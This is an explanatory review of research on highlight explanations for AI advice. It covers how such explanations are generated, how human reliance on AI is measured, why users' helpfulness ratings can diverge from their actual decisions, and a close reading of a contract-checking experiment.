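# Users' ratings of AI explanations and the effect of highlighted evidence on their decisions

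## Highlights, advice and the measurement of reliance

A highlight explanation marks the parts of an input, such as words, passages or image regions, that supposedly mattered for an AI system's output. It usually accompanies AI advice, where the system proposes an answer and a person makes the final decision. In one example, the screen shows a non-disclosure agreement and a claim about it, such as that the recipient must return all documents when the agreement ends. It also shows the AI's verdict (the contract supports the claim, contradicts it, or does not address it) and a confidence score from 0 to 100. Some words in the contract are coloured, with stronger colour for words that have higher importance scores.

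Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, built this screen for people with a background in law or administration. The verdicts came from Flan-T5-3B, a 2022 language model that the researchers had trained further on contracts. They coloured the top 5, 10 or 20% of words, and readers could fold away the sections that had no colour. Folding these away leaves much less of the contract to check, which saves time if the decisive clause is coloured but may lead to a wrong answer if it isn't.

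Researchers have studied whether coloured highlights help users by asking them and by counting what they decided. The two methods sometimes give different answers. To understand why, readers need to know what a highlight is and exactly what the researchers counted.

### How highlights are made

Software that colours a text needs a score for every token, the word or word fragment that a language model handles as one unit. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) groups colouring methods by where these scores come from.

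The simplest method deletes or masks a word and records how much the model's output changes. If removing "return" lowers the model's probability for "supports" from 0.90 to 0.55, "return" scores 0.35. Instead of deleting words, gradient methods measure the rate at which the output changes as the numbers that represent a word change. Input×Gradient, the method behind the contract screen, multiplies this rate, called the gradient, by the numbers themselves. LIME removes many random sets of words from the text, fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs for these variants, and uses the weights as scores. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the change a word makes when it joins each possible subset of the other words. This divides credit fairly among words that matter only together, but the number of subsets doubles with every added word, so practical versions use samples.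 Some researchers use attention weights, which a language model already computes as it combines information across a text, though others dispute that these weights indicate importance. For images, a gradient method called GradCAM shades regions.

Human annotators can also make highlights, by reading the contract and marking the sentences that settle the claim. Researchers mostly use these highlights as a standard for judging machine-made ones, but some have shown them to users, who can't tell from the colour whether a person or an algorithm marked a sentence. Of the eight earlier experiments that Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues list in their overview, two displayed evidence that people had extracted by hand, and they count both as cases where the explanation helped.

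A highlight can be judged on its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model computed, and on its plausibility, which is how convincing or sensible it looks to a person. Suppose the highlight falls on the sentence about returning documents, which a lawyer would also have picked. The highlight is plausible, but the model may have based its verdict mainly on a stock phrase near the top that happened to go with "supports" in its training contracts. The scoring method, which only approximates the model, may have missed this, in which case the highlight is not faithful. A faithful highlight can also be implausible if it lands on commas and articles, which users will find baffling.

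Nobody can observe a model's reasons directly, so researchers test faithfulness by changing the input. One test, comprehensiveness, removes the highlighted words and checks whether the model's confidence in its verdict drops. Another, sufficiency, keeps only the highlighted words and checks whether the verdict stays the same. Sun describes the limits of both tests. A contract with words removed is unlike the texts the model learned from, so confidence may drop because the text is damaged, not because the missing words mattered. Removal can also take away useful context, and each test captures only one kind of dependence between highlight and verdict.

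Plausibility is usually measured by how much the highlights overlap with those marked by human annotators. Sun compared highlights on single words with highlights that link pairs of spans, such as a phrase in the claim and the matching phrase in the evidence. Linked spans did best on most properties, but even among these, there was a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with the human annotators.

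*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) draws on a distinction between how a model decides and how one ought to decide. Explanations that score the features of an input, such as LIME, Shapley values and GradCAM, show only how the model decides. So even when a highlight is perfectly faithful to the model, a user who sees the wrong clause highlighted can catch the mistake only by knowing the task well enough to recognise or work out which clause is the right one.

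### Liking, changing and improving

Experiments with users are needed to tell whether a highlight helps. It is useful to measure separately whether users liked the explanation, whether it changed their decisions, and whether it made those decisions better.

A helpfulness rating, in which users report on a scale how far an explanation helped or affected them, measures whether they felt helped. To find out whether a highlight changes their decisions, researchers must compare decisions made with and without it. To find out whether it improves those decisions, they must also know the right answer to each case. A highlight could be rated highly without changing or improving decisions. For example, a user might see that the highlighted text supports her view of a contract, feel reassured and give a high rating, but keep the answer she already had. Another user might be just as pleased with the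 highlight but abandon a right answer for a wrong one.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, sharply distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the act of following advice in the final decision and can be observed. They give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but follows the advice anyway because it is the best option available. A client can also trust an adviser in general and still reject a particular recommendation.

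Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. They concluded that impressions such as trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on an AI appropriately. A user may express high trust in a system because it tends to agree with them. Of the 22 experiments, 16 reported accuracy and 13 reported overreliance, but only four collected ratings of usefulness or helpfulness, which limits the opportunities to compare such ratings with behaviour.

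It is also hard to tell whether a changed decision is a better one. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations in ordinary sentences, a different form from highlights. In two comparisons, these explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. But their effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If right advice is common enough, explanations can produce such a gain just by making people more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong.

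### Measures of reliance

The simplest behavioural measure of reliance is agreement, the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. Another measure, switching, is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the AI's answer. Researchers can compute both without knowing the correct answers, so neither shows whether users were right to rely on the AI.

Researchers who know the right answers can separate overreliance, which is following wrong advice, from underreliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, combines both kinds of error in one number. Time is harder to interpret than any of these measures. A user who finishes sooner may have found the decisive clause faster or may have stopped reading the rest, so saving time is a gain only if accuracy doesn't fall. Time also matters in expert work because, as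 Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues note, skilled people with all the time they want often reach the right answer alone, and AI advice then adds little.

Researchers commonly measure overreliance by counting how often the final decision matches the AI's when the AI was wrong. This overstates overreliance because a person may reach the same wrong answer independently. If a clause about returning documents is badly drafted, the model may misread it, and so may a careful paralegal who pays no attention to the model. The paralegal's error still counts as overreliance. The apparent benefit of correct advice is inflated in the same way, since a user who ends up right when the AI is right may have been right all along.

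The remedy is a two-step design, in which people decide once before and once after seeing the advice. Schemmer and colleagues took the idea from older research on human advisers, and Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of their 22 experiments. If each of the three elements (first answer, advice, final answer) can be right or wrong, there are eight possible outcomes. In four of them the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong. Schemmer and colleagues set these four aside. Where everything matches from start to finish, nobody can say whether the user relied on the AI or on herself, and where two wrong opinions somehow lead to a right final answer, something other than reliance has happened. The other four involve a real conflict, and from them the authors build two ratios:

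Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Both measures run from 0 to 1. A user who always adopts the AI's advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and one who never does scores 0 and 1. Only someone who can tell good advice from bad will score high on both. Schemmer and colleagues expect perfect scores to remain a theoretical goal, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could detect.

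When to ask for the first and second answers depends on what a researcher wants to isolate. Schemmer and colleagues asked for a first answer without any help, then showed one group the advice alone and another group the advice with highlights. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues let people reveal the AI's verdict before their first answer and added the highlights afterwards, so that any later change of mind followed the highlights rather than the verdict. They considered asking for three answers, one alone, one after the verdict and one after the highlights, but decided against it because it would tire people and because someone who has already answered twice is less likely to change their answer. They also offered an "I don't know" option in most conditions, since a forced choice can make people look more reliant than they would be at work, where they could hold off deciding.

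All of these measures require each case to have one right answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that nearly all the work so far concerns classification tasks of this kind, and that the output of generative AI often has no fixed right answer.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. A user makes 100 decisions, each between two options, and the AI's advice is right in 80 of them. In those 80, the user's initial answer is right 50 times and wrong 30 times. In the 20 where the AI is wrong, the user's initial answer is right 12 times and wrong 8 times. Without the advice, the user would get 62 right.

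This example assumes that the user keeps the first answer when the AI agrees with it. With advice but no highlights, the user corrects 15 of the 30 wrong answers and keeps 8 of the 12 right ones, so final accuracy is 50 + 15 + 8 = 73. With highlights added, the user corrects 21 wrong answers but keeps only 5 right ones, and accuracy rises to 50 + 21 + 5 = 76.

| Measure | Out of | Without highlights | With highlights |
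|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 100 decisions | 77% | 86% |
| Switching to the AI's answer | 42 initial disagreements | 45% | 67% |
| Overreliance, simple count | 20 pieces of wrong advice | 60% | 75% |
| Overreliance, right first answers only | 12 of those 20 | 33% | 58% |
| Underreliance, simple count | 80 pieces of right advice | 19% | 11% |
| Relative AI reliance | 30 wrong first answers, right advice | 50% | 70% |
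| Relative self-reliance | 12 right first answers, wrong advice | 67% | 42% |
| Accuracy | 100 decisions | 73% | 76% |

The two ratios show that the user has become more likely to follow the AI whether or not it is right, although the highlights look like a modest success on accuracy alone.

The rows on overreliance include wrong answers that users reached independently. Without highlights, 12 final decisions match the AI's wrong advice, but in 8 of these the user was wrong before the advice appeared. In only 4 did the advice lead the user to abandon a right answer. The overreliance percentage also depends on the denominator. Those 4 cases are 33% of the 12 right first answers, but under 10% of all 42 initial disagreements, which is the denominator in a formula in the appendix of Raees and Papangelis. Two papers that both report overreliance may therefore have measured different things, and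 their percentages can't be compared without checking the methods.

Does the user with highlights do well enough? One demanding standard is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together decide better than either does alone. In the notation of Schemmer and colleagues, the team must reach

P(human and AI) > max( P(human), P(AI) )

The user here reaches 76, above the 62 she would reach alone but below the AI's 80. She would have scored higher by following all the advice without reading anything. To pass 80 with the same 21 corrections, she would have to reject wrong advice in at least 10 of the 12 cases instead of 5. Chen and colleagues note that many experiments did not observe complementary performance.

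Researchers disagree about what this implies. Schemmer and colleagues argue that if an AI's errors were entirely random, the best policy would be to always follow it if it is better on average and never if it is worse. Judging case by case helps only where people can spot a pattern in the errors. Fok and Weld, in work that Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues cite, judge reliance by expected performance, so it is reasonable to accept advice from an AI that outperforms people, even in the cases where the advice turns out to be wrong. On that view, the highlights in the example helped the user by pushing her towards the better decision-maker. This is a fair point, but it leaves little reason to have her check the contract at all, and it holds only as long as the AI is the better decision-maker.

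If the AI were right in only 50 of 100 decisions and every rate stayed the same, highlights would make the user less accurate. The user would start out wrong in 18.75 of the 50 cases with right advice (the same rate as 30 in 80) and right in 30 of the 50 cases with wrong advice (the same rate as 12 in 20). Highlights would raise corrections from 50% to 70% of the 18.75, a gain of 3.75, and lower correct refusals from two thirds to five twelfths of the 30, a loss of 7.5. Accuracy would fall by 3.75 points, from about 60.6 to 56.9. If *a* is the share of right advice, the change in accuracy is 0.075*a* − 0.15(1 − *a*), which is zero when the AI is right two thirds of the time.

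Researchers often choose the share of wrong advice themselves. Schemmer and colleagues, for instance, had a model that was right on 86% of hotel reviews, but they drew a sample on which it was right on half so that wrong advice would come up often enough to study. A gain or loss in accuracy in such an experiment is weak evidence of how the same tool would affect accuracy in an office where errors are rarer. The two ratios apply better to other settings, but only if people behave as they did in the experiment, and they may behave differently after just noticing three mistakes by the AI.

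## How users are asked whether an explanation helped

Researchers need only a question and a scale to collect a helpfulness rating, whereas reliance ratios require an answer key and two decisions from each user on every case. But researchers may ask about the explanation, the whole AI system or everything on the screen, and they may ask whether it helped users make a decision or helped them understand.

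### The questions and their scales

In the smaller of their two contract experiments, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues had readers rate the impact of the explanation on each decision. Some readers saw highlighted words and others saw the training contracts that had influenced the model most. The average rating was 2.56, between "slightly" and "moderately". This rating doesn't distinguish helpful effects from harmful ones. A highlight can affect a decision by leading the reader to the right clause, by exposing a mistake in the AI's verdict or by misleading her. The researchers also asked readers to describe the effect in their own words. One wrote that the highlighted sentences did not fit the AI's answer, and that this had led to a different final decision.

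In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked each of their 208 online participants several questions. Each participant judged eight claims of the kind professional fact-checkers examine. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an openly available language model from 2024, gave a verdict and a certainty score for each claim, and participants could open the two source documents behind the verdict. One group also read an explanation of the verdict in ordinary sentences, and another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty. A control group read only a sentence restating the verdict and the score.

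After each claim, participants rated how useful the explanation was to their decision, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). They also ticked what they had based the decision on: the AI's verdict, its certainty, its explanation, the source documents, their own knowledge or something else. At the end, they rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the explanations were "in determining how reliable the system was", and wrote in free text why the explanations had or hadn't been useful.

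The usefulness and helpfulness ratings concern different outcomes. A 7 for usefulness means that the explanation helped someone decide whether to use the AI's verdict on one claim or do more research, while a 5 for helpfulness means that the explanations as a whole helped someone judge the system. Warren and colleagues had first planned to ask whether each claim was true or false, but in trial sessions people concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI.

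The results depended on the question asked. Participants who read about the model's uncertainty gave higher helpfulness ratings at the end than the control group did, but the two groups' usefulness ratings for individual claims did not differ detectably. The three groups' responses to ten statements about trust in the system did not differ detectably either.

Other researchers have asked about more than the explanation. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked users how much they agreed that the AI's information was helpful. A user might agree because the highlights helped her, or because the AI's answer was useful even though she ignored the highlights.

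Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, proposed a standard questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Users rate how far they agree with statements about an explanation, for example that it is satisfying, has enough detail and lets them understand how the system works. Most of the statements concern understanding, though a few concern use, such as whether the explanation helps users judge when to trust the system. Someone who has read a clear account of how a contract checker scores words could agree with most of the statements without knowing whether its verdict on a particular contract is right. Dodge and Burnett, in *Position*, consider satisfaction methods reasonable for assessing one explanation or a few, but argue that researchers need better ways to measure an explanation's "goodness" to assess explanations on a larger scale. In Hoffman's terms,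 measuring goodness means checking an explanation against set criteria instead of asking its users.

| What users report | Object | Outcome | Format | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact (contracts) | Highlights or training contracts | Decision on a claim about a contract | Labelled scale | After each claim |
| Usefulness (fact-checking) | One explanation | Decision whether to use the AI's verdict | 1 to 7 | After each claim |
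| Information used (fact-checking) | Everything on the screen, and own knowledge | Decision whether to use the AI's verdict | Ticked boxes | After each claim |
| Helpfulness (fact-checking) | All the explanations | Judgement of the system's reliability | 1 to 5 | At the end |
| Trust (fact-checking) | The AI system | Willingness to depend on it | Ten statements, 1 to 5 | At the end |
| Satisfaction (Hoffman scale) | The explanation | Mostly understanding | Agreement with statements | After use |

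A scale that runs from "not at all" to "extremely" useful leaves no way to report harm. A user who realises that an explanation misled her can only choose 1, the same answer as someone who ignored it. Labels can also be ambiguous. In the helpfulness question as Warren and colleagues print it, "somewhat helpful" is the label for both 2 and 4, with "neither" between them. This may be a misprint, but if participants saw the same labels, a 2 is hard to interpret.

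Ratings from different experiments are not comparable either. The contract readers gave 2.56 for impact and the fact-checking participants gave an average of 4.93 for usefulness, but the questions and scales differed, and the researchers had warned the contract readers that the AI was probably wrong.

The timing of the question matters most when users learn the right answer. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues gave readers feedback on their decisions, whereas Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, withheld it so that it would not affect participants' trust in the AI. A user who made an error by relying on a highlight may call it helpful before feedback and misleading afterwards. The earlier rating better records how the explanation felt when the user decided. The later one reflects whether the decision was right, but the user might have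 made the same decision without the highlight.

### A comparison with a decision nobody made

To say that a highlight helped her, a reader has to compare her decision with the one she would have made without it, and she never made that decision. Suppose Y₁ is 1 if she decides correctly with the highlight and 0 if she doesn't, and Y₀ is the same for a decision without it. The effect of the highlight on this decision is then

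Y₁ − Y₀

which is 1 if the highlight rescued her from an error, −1 if it caused one, and 0 if she would have been equally right or wrong without it. Nobody can observe both terms for the same person and case. Experimenters get round this by assigning people at random to see highlights or not and comparing the averages of the two groups, which gives the average effect but not the effect on any one decision. A rating is the reader's own guess about her case.

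In a two-step design, users answer once before seeing the highlight and again afterward, which makes it easier for them to guess what they would have decided without it. But they might have changed their first answer on a second look even without the highlight. Measuring how often this happens requires a comparison group that reconsiders without seeing a highlight.

Psychologists have long doubted that people can judge accurately what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment in which people read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without some vivid passages, and reported its emotional impact. Leaving the passages out made no detectable difference. Yet most people who had read them said the passages had increased the impact, and people who saw them only afterwards made similar predictions. Nisbett and Wilson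 concluded that people often explain their reactions by applying a common-sense theory about what usually causes them, rather than by observing the actual cause. Highlighting the relevant clause of a contract seems like it should help, so a user who reasons this way will report that it did.

People can also fail to recognise something that did influence them. In another of their experiments, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason. A reader who notices a clause because it is highlighted may likewise not say that the highlight helped her.

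People also tend to overrate their own understanding. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out how the devices worked. After trying, people lowered their ratings. Byrne, cited by Spillner and colleagues, warns that this tendency, called the illusion of explanatory depth, also affects users' reports of satisfaction with AI explanations. A practical remedy is to have users predict what the AI will do in a new case before they rate how well they understand the AI.

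Self-reports still have some value. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people are often right when the true cause is also the obvious one. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people can report what they are attending to while they work, even if they are poor judges of causes afterwards. "I looked at the clause about copies because it was coloured" is therefore better evidence than "the colours improved my decision". In Warren and colleagues' trial sessions, five people thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers could ask them why they had just opened a document.

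### Why researchers still collect ratings

Ratings are cheap, and researchers can collect them even for generative AI, where there is often no answer key.

Free-text answers can also show why an explanation helped, which a count of decisions can't. In the smaller contract experiment, all of the model's verdicts were wrong, and Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues had expected the highlights to help readers by exposing its faulty reasoning. Readers' comments showed that they more often used the highlights to find the relevant part of the contract. The researchers inferred that the model could find the evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, and they suggested telling users this.

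Ratings are also relevant to whether people will use a tool when they aren't paid to. Spillner and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which interfaces that made users think before accepting advice reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but users liked these interfaces less. If an office chose such an interface based only on the reliance figures, its staff might switch it off.

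Most researchers in this field now collect both ratings and behavioural measures. Raees and Papangelis found ratings in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Eight experiments asked users how confident they were in their decisions, which was the most common question. Five asked about mental effort, and only four about how well users understood the advice. A user can be confident for reasons unrelated to the explanation, so confidence ratings give little information about whether the explanation helped. The review can't show how many researchers rely on ratings alone, because all 22 experiments measured behaviour. Raees and Papangelis criticise the lack of a common framework for choosing ratings.

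They also report that 20 of the 22 experiments tested novices, mostly members of the public or online workers. This weakens one of the best arguments for ratings. For example, the opinions of people who never check contracts are a poor guide to whether paralegals will use a contract checker.

### Ratings of text that users have only skimmed

Users may also rate an explanation they have barely read. Spillner and colleagues encountered this problem in a study of trust and changed the subject of their paper as a result. They asked people to predict whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out, using a table of grades, credits, family background and tuition debts. Each participant judged 15 students, first alone and then after seeing the suggestion of an AI that was right about 11 of them. One group saw only the suggestion. The other three also saw how much each item in the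 table had counted, shown as red and green highlights, a bar chart or a written text. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance for the group without explanations and the group with highlights, while a simple trained model produced them for the other two groups.

To test attention in the round with bar charts and texts, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong option. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. Across the study, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 44.8% of cases. Their accuracy still rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's suggestions to 72.3% afterwards.

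The accuracy figures pool all four groups, including the one without explanations, so they don't show that the explanations helped people who hardly looked at them. The suggestions alone could have produced the gain, since someone who copied all of them would have scored 73.3%, slightly more than the participants did.

People were also less careless than the 87% suggests. The hidden test happened to fall on the easiest case, where everyone who saw it had already chosen correctly and the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read on. In general, participants spent about half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. A careful reader might also have seen the instruction and refused to choose an answer that contradicted both the table and the AI. Spillner and colleagues concluded that the test was a poor measure of whether people took the task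 seriously.

Ratings can be a poor measure of whether an explanation helped. A user who only glances at a paragraph of reasons for the answer she has already chosen can still sincerely call it useful. Her rating then reflects the presence of an explanation, and perhaps its length and format, but very little of its content. She might have given the same rating to a version with a serious mistake in it.

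The format of the explanation affected decisions in this study. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, the odds of switching to its answer were about 6.5 times as high with a written explanation as with none, though this estimate is imprecise. With highlights, the odds were about 1.5 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The written explanations may not have helped people tell good suggestions from bad ones. Among participants with no previous experience of AI, those who read them switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong.

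Researchers who want to interpret ratings therefore need some record of what users read. Reading time is a crude measure, since a short highlight takes less time to read than a paragraph. Recording clicks is better where users have to open something, such as the source documents in the fact-checking experiment. Asking users a question about the explanation's content is better still. Yet Raees and Papangelis found that even researchers who design interfaces to make users engage more closely with advice rarely measure whether users do so.

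### How to analyse ratings

Ratings should be compared with a baseline, ideally from a group that sees the same screen without a real explanation. In a study by Warren and colleagues, the control group saw a sentence that only restated the verdict and its certainty, and rated its usefulness at 4.70 out of 7 on average. Explanations of the verdict received 5.12. Their content therefore added only 0.42 points, which the 5.12 alone would not show.

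Researchers should also separate ratings given when the advice was right from those given when it was wrong, and do this in the control group too. In the fact-checking experiment, every group rated explanations as more useful when the advice was right. The difference was larger in the control group (0.92 points) than in the groups given explanations of the verdict (0.71) or of uncertainty (0.60). Participants therefore seem to have been reacting largely to the verdict and the source documents, rather than using the explanations to notice errors.

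When the advice is wrong, a high rating can mean that the explanation helped users notice the error or that it made the error convincing. Researchers can tell these apart by comparing the ratings of users who rejected the advice with those of users who followed it. Suppose 100 users see the same wrong advice. The 60 who follow it give the explanation an average rating of 6, and the 40 who reject it give an average of 3. The overall average is 4.8, mostly because of the ratings from users the AI misled.

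Finally, some people give high ratings to everything, and some cases are easier to explain than others. If the generous raters happen to land in one group, its explanations will look better than they are. A mixed model, a standard statistical method for repeated answers, estimates these influences separately:

rating = average + explanation type + right or wrong advice + interaction of the two + person + case + remaining variation

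The interaction term shows whether an explanation raises ratings more when the advice is right than when it is wrong. The person term accounts for how generously each rater scores overall, and the case term for differences between individual contracts or claims.

Spillner and colleagues used a model of this kind to analyze how long people took to make their second decision. After the model had accounted for factors such as the type of explanation and whether the AI agreed, lasting differences between people made up about a quarter of the remaining variation, and differences between cases made up only about 1%. The split may well be different for ratings, and differences between cases probably account for more of the variation when the cases vary as much as real contracts do.

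Having few cases also limits how far a result applies, however many people take part. The 208 participants in the fact-checking experiment gave 1,664 usefulness ratings, but these covered only eight claims, and the advice was wrong for four of them. Warren and colleagues ran their statistical tests across participants, so the results are good evidence of how other people would rate explanations of the same eight claims, but much weaker evidence of how people would rate explanations of new ones.

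## Checking legal claims against contracts

To check a claim against a contract, a reader has to find the relevant clause and decide what it implies. Highlights directly help only with finding the clause. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues tested in both contract experiments whether this help leads to better decisions. In the second, they also asked readers how, if at all, the explanations had helped them.

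### The task and the model

The contracts and claims come from a dataset that Koreeda and Manning presented in *ContractNLI* (2021). They argued that software for checking contracts would be useful because a typical large American company has 20,000 to 40,000 contracts in force. The dataset has 607 non-disclosure agreements and 17 claims, and each claim is paired with every agreement. One claim is that the recipient must not reveal that the parties have made or negotiated the agreement. Annotators labelled each pair according to whether the contract supports the claim, contradicts it or does not mention it, and these "gold labels" are treated as the correct answers.

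Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues gave their readers whole contracts, which average about 1,630 words, so finding the relevant clause is a large part of the work. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tests for language models, uses the same data, but the model only has to decide whether a short excerpt supports the claim.

The researchers chose this task after reviewing 53 datasets from research on explaining language models. They wanted a task with a real use, realistic texts and some risk of harm from a wrong answer. It also had to be one that people find laborious or do badly. Only four datasets met these conditions and had no serious quality problems. The model also had to be good enough to be worth consulting, but not so good that nobody needed to check it.

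Flan-T5-3B met this last condition. The researchers measured its performance with F1, a score that combines precision and recall. For the label "contradicts", precision is the share of the model's "contradicts" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of real contradictions that the model finds. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On the test contracts, the model identified contradictions with 68.7% precision and 82.7% recall, for an F1 of 75.0%. Its F1 was 93.1% for supported claims and 89.9% for claims that the contract does not mention. F1 is more informative than accuracy when one label is rare. Contradictions are rare in this dataset, so a model that never predicted "contradicts" could still be right most of the time, but its F1 for that label would be zero. BERT-Large, the best earlier model, had an F1 of only 35.7% on contradictions.

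Flan-T5-3B was wrong about 237 of the 2,091 test pairs, or 11.3%. Its confidence score was little help to readers in spotting these errors. The researchers had adjusted the score to reflect the model's accuracy, but still found no clear relation between the two. The model could also process only about 4,200 tokens, while the longest contracts have around 8,000. The researchers cut off the excess, so the decisive clause in a very long contract could be in text that the model never processed and the highlights could not mark.

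### Five presentations

The researchers recruited people online who had a degree in administration and law, worked in legal functions and were fluent in English. Some recruits had behaved suspiciously in early trials, so everyone first took a six-question exam on contracts. About 74% passed by answering at least five correctly.

In a small trial without AI, five such people each judged one claim against a short contract and one against a contract of about 1,650 words. All five were right about the short contract and four about the long one. The researchers put readers under time pressure in the main experiment so that AI advice would have room to help. Readers had three minutes to answer a simple question that showed they had looked at the contract, then seven minutes to judge the claim. Each reader worked through up to six contracts.

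The experiment compared five ways of presenting the task:

1. **Verdict and confidence.** Readers could press a button to see the AI's verdict and its confidence score. The button became available only after a random delay, of 30 to 45 seconds in some rounds and 50 to 70 in others, and nobody could move on in the first 90 seconds. The researchers wanted people to start thinking for themselves before they saw the advice.
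2. **Role and record.** Readers could also answer "I don't know". They read that they were paralegals in a law firm and saw an invented record of their past mistakes, which sometimes included a reprimand for declining to answer too often.
3. **Feedback.** After each decision, readers also learned what it meant for the client, such as a lawsuit for breach of contract. GPT-4 wrote these texts, and the researchers revised them.
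4. **Highlights.** Readers gave a first answer as in the second presentation. They then saw the highlighted contract, answered again and received feedback.
5. **Training examples.** This presentation followed the same steps, but instead of highlights on the contract itself, readers saw the three training contracts that had most influenced the model's verdict, with the most important words coloured.

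Comparing the third and fourth presentations comes closest to isolating the effect of highlights, but readers with highlights also had a second chance to answer. The screen with the highlights seems to have shown the AI's verdict as well, so readers who had not pressed the button would have seen both there for the first time. A gain could come from the highlights, the second chance to answer, or the verdict.

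Practice might also account for some of the improvement in the later presentations, because the researchers ran them one after another and people could take part in more than one.

### Decisions with and without highlights

The researchers collected 1,108 judgements, a little over 220 for each presentation. They aimed for equal numbers of supported, contradicted and unmentioned claims.

| Presentation | F1 points below the AI alone | Reader right when AI right | Reader right when AI wrong | Verdicts revealed, out of 6 | "I don't know" |
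|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence | 17.0 | 76.0% | 28.1% | 3.8 | not offered |
| Role and record | 18.5 | 77.3% | 14.3% | 3.3 | 3.3% |
| Feedback | 10.7 | 84.2% | 26.9% | 3.6 | 1.7% |
| Highlights | 9.6 | 87.0% | 14.8% | not reported | 0.6% |
| Training examples | 10.0 | 86.3% | 15.4% | not reported | 0.0% |

When the AI was right, readers with highlights were right in 87.0% of cases, against 84.2% for readers with feedback alone. Each figure is based on just under 200 cases, so the 2.8-point difference could easily be due to chance. The larger gain had come earlier, when feedback raised the rate from 77.3% to 84.2%, an improvement the researchers report as statistically significant. Readers with feedback did not press the button much more often than the others, so they may have read more carefully once mistakes had imaginary consequences.

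When the AI was wrong, readers were right in 14.8% of cases with highlights and 26.9% with feedback alone. This difference does not show that highlights made people worse at catching errors, because there were very few errors to catch. The percentages fit 4 right answers out of 27 and 7 out of 26, so the whole difference may amount to three decisions. The rate also varied about as much without highlights, from 28.1% in the first presentation to 14.3% in the second.

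All five groups did worse than the AI alone, by at least 9.6 F1 points. By a rough count, readers in the highlights group gave wrong answers on about 25 of the AI's 195 or so right verdicts and corrected four of its 27 or so wrong ones. They therefore got about 21 fewer answers right than if they had accepted every verdict. That is a little over 9% of the total, close to the measured gap. To match the AI, they would have had to correct nearly all its errors or reject far fewer of its right verdicts.

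In the three presentations without explanations, readers looked at the verdict in only 55% to 63% of cases, so these rates don't measure reliance alone.

When reader and AI were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer at least 80% of the time. With three possible answers, independent, random errors would match about half the time. Readers may have copied the AI's verdict, or both may have misread the text in the same way. In some cases both may have been right and the gold label wrong, which was a serious problem in the second experiment. Readers' average confidence was between "moderately" and "highly" confident even when their answers were wrong.

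### Changes of mind after the explanation

Readers answered before and after seeing the explanation, so the researchers could count how many changed their answers. They published a breakdown for three starting points.

| AI's verdict | Reader's first answer | Cases | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 46 | 11 corrected, 36 still wrong |
| Right | Right | 323 | 15 changed to a wrong answer |
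| Wrong | Right | 8 | 3 changed to a wrong answer, 5 still right |

In these cases, 11 readers' answers changed for the better and 18 for the worse. This difference could easily be due to chance, so it isn't good evidence that highlights do harm, but it doesn't support the idea that they help either. The researchers concluded that highlights do not consistently reduce overreliance or underreliance, and may sometimes increase them.

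The 11 corrected answers and the 36 that stayed wrong add up to 47, not the reported 46. The 36 is probably right, because its breakdown by confidence adds up, but either the 11 or the 46 could be a misprint.

It is also unclear which readers the breakdown covers. Its title refers to highlights, but it includes 369 cases in which the AI was right, and the researchers aimed for only about 240 judgements per presentation. The most likely reason is that they pooled the highlights group with the group that saw training examples, which also contained highlights. If so, the figures combine results for two rather different kinds of explanation.

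The 15 changes from a right answer to a wrong one are puzzling because the AI's verdict agreed with the readers' first answers. A coloured clause may have seemed to contradict those answers, or the readers may just have had second thoughts. The 11 corrections may also have come from second thoughts, or from the AI's verdict if the reader had not revealed it earlier. Nobody answered twice without an explanation in between, so there is no way to know how many of these changes would have happened after a second look alone.

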